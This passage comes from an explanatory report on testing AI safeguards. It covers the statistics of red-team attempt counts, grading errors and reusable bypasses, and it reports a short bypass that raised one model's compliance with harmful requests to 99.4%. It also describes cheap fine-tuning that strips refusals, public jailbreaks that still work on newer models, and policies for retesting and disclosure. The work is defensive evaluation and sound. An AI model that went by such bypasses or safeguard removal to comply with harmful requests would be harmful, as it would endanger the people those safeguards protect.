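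| 0.1% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 10% |

A safeguard that fails on 0.5% of attempts would therefore pass the 300-attempt test about one time in five, and then almost certainly fail against a patient attacker. To be 95% confident that an attacker making 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the provider would need to run about 58,000 attempts without a single success. A program might do that in a day, but people would need nearly 5,000 hours at five minutes per attempt.

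The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. If the 300 attempts were 30 different requests, each repeated ten times, and each request always got the same response, the testers have only 30 independent results. The upper limit would then be about 10% instead of 1%. NIST's statistical guidance, which ExecutiveGov summarises, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of questions. Likewise, a low success rate on the testers' requests is weak evidence about kinds of request they never tried.

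Grading errors change the result too. If the grader overlooks half of the successful attacks, the upper limit after 300 apparent failures doubles to about 2%. A grader can also exaggerate the danger by overlooking mistakes in an answer, as Kaunismaa and colleagues' graders often did, and crediting the attacker with instructions that wouldn't work. People with relevant expertise should check a sample of the grades, including some for answers marked harmless.

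How many attempts an attacker can make depends on what happens after a failure. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of their professional hacking exercises. Someone searching for flaws in a private copy of a program could try that many times without anyone noticing, but hundreds of failed attempts on a company's live network would probably set off alarms. A success rate that is acceptable in one setting can therefore be far too high in another.

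### Successes that others can copy

An average success rate does not show whether the successes were lucky or repeatable. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds because the attacker has found a reliable method, everyone who learns the method can use it, whereas after a lucky success the next person has to start again.

In tests by the safety organisation FAR.AI, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with only 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the requests included one short, reusable bypass (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). If a test used this bypass once for every 99 direct requests, the average compliance rate could be about 1.3%. That average would be accurate for the mixture, but a provider could learn almost nothing from it about how often the model would comply with an attacker who had copied the bypass.

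Copying is even easier when someone changes the weights. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at $1,200, which is $1.20 per person if 1,000 people download the modified model.

A provider should report the success rate of the best reusable attack separately from the average. When an attack works, the testers can try it on new requests and then give it to someone with no special skill. If that person also succeeds, the provider should assume that anyone could. It should also record how long the testers took to find the attack, since a method that took a team six months is less worrying than one that took an afternoon, at least until somebody publishes it.

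Differencing on a dashboard is just as easy to repeat and share. A manager who learns how to isolate one colleague's rating can use the same steps on the next colleague and easily explain them to another manager.

### Checking that the product is still useful

The provider should choose a set of ordinary tasks before the test and measure how well honest customers can do them with the restriction in place. For the staff assistant, these might include comparing departments, finding out whether morale has improved and summarising common complaints.

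The same statistics apply to false refusals as to attacks. If the assistant answers all of 300 honest requests in a test, the provider can be 95% confident that it wrongly refuses fewer than about 1% of such requests. The requests should include some that resemble attacks. For example, a manager asking why one team's score has fallen is a much better test than a manager asking for the company's average.

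Testers should also measure how useful the assistant remains to the attacker after tampering. TamperBench accounts for this by capping how much ability the model can lose. If fine-tuning removes the assistant's refusals but leaves it unable to read a table, the director has gained very little.

### Who should run the test

The people who built a restriction know it well, but they may still hold the assumptions that make it weak. They also have an interest in finishing on time. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends choosing red teams partly for their independence and lack of conflicting incentives. It also suggests waiving terms of service and legal liability, because the test would otherwise breach any contract that bans attacks on the product.

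Outside testing can find many weaknesses. According to CEPA, a think tank, the UK's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen in GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI fixed them all before release.

The terms of outside testing matter too. METR's review of gpt-oss was useful, but METR didn't run the attacks itself, so it wasn't a second-party test. In a stronger arrangement, the outside team would choose its own attacks, have the same access as a deployer, and agree in advance on what it may publish.

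A provider that can't afford an outside laboratory could ask a friendly customer to attack the product, using fictional data. The customer would know the menus and everyday workarounds better than most security experts do. It probably wouldn't know how to retrain a model, so the customer's test could supplement an expert test but not replace it.

### Testing again and publishing what failed

A test result applies to the version the testers attacked. The provider should repeat the test when it changes the model, a filter, a default setting or the list of available tools. It should also repeat the test when someone publishes a new attack, even if the product hasn't changed.

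The provider should keep every successful attack in a permanent collection and run the whole collection against each new version. This would have caught a weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports FAR.AI's finding that a public jailbreak for the previous model worked on the new one without any changes.

Retesting is less useful once people have downloaded open weights, but the provider can still warn deployers, correct its published claims and use the results to decide about the next release.

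Publishing only the good results makes them hard to interpret. The safeguard in the earlier example, which fails on 0.5% of attempts, passes a 300-attempt test 22% of the time. A provider that runs five such tests has about a 72% chance of getting at least one clean result. If it publishes only that one, readers will think the safeguard is much stronger than it is.

A useful report gives the claim tested, the attackers' budget and access, the number of attempts, every kind of success, and what the provider fixed or decided to accept. The provider can leave out the working attack, at least until a fix is in place, and share the details privately with other providers that may have the same weakness. If people already use the attack widely, keeping it secret mostly hurts honest deployers who need to protect themselves.

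### When the restriction fails

A provider whose restriction fails can repair it and test again. If it can't find a repair that works, it has four main choices.

A provider can keep the function on its own servers. The staff-survey provider could hold the raw answers and the privacy budget itself. A model provider could offer hosted access instead of weights and improve its filters after a new attack, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. But a hospital that isn't allowed to send patient records outside its own network might be unable to use the product. A customer who builds a business on a hosted model also depends on the provider's prices and decisions.

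The provider can remove the capability. The survey assistant, for example, might report only on departments, not teams. For a language model, the provider could filter hazardous material out of the training data, but it has to check whether the filtering worked. OpenAI cut the amount of text from several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut. A deeper cut might have had more effect, but it would also have made the model less useful to students and researchers.

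The provider can delay the release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3's weights. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time, so the provider should decide what has to happen before the release, such as repairing certain flaws or finishing an outside test, and wait until it's done.

Or it can accept the risk. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss, reasoning that even a retrained version would add little to what people could already do. This can be reasonable when the benefits are large and the possible harm is limited. But the people who would be harmed often don't make the decision. Without asking Ana, the survey provider and the director might both accept a 5% chance that someone can identify her rating.

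### What this costs honest deployers

Most deployers aren't hostile, but restrictions designed to stop hostile ones also affect them. Some lose functions they would have used responsibly. A manager of a team of four may get no survey results, and a security company may have to prove its identity before it can use a model to look for flaws. Identity checks are easier for a large company with a legal department than for a student or a small charity.

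A provider that spends a million dollars on a worst-case test will probably pass some of that on to customers, and a small provider can't spend that much. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with cheap automated tests and moving to expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. If a model can't answer basic questions about a dangerous subject even with its refusals removed, a month of expert attacks may be unnecessary.

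The provider can reduce these drawbacks by limiting a restriction to the function that failed. If only the team comparisons leak ratings, it can withdraw those and leave the company-wide results alone. If its staff read each request to loosen a setting, the provider can also grant an exception to a hospital with a good reason and refuse a director who wants to expose one employee.
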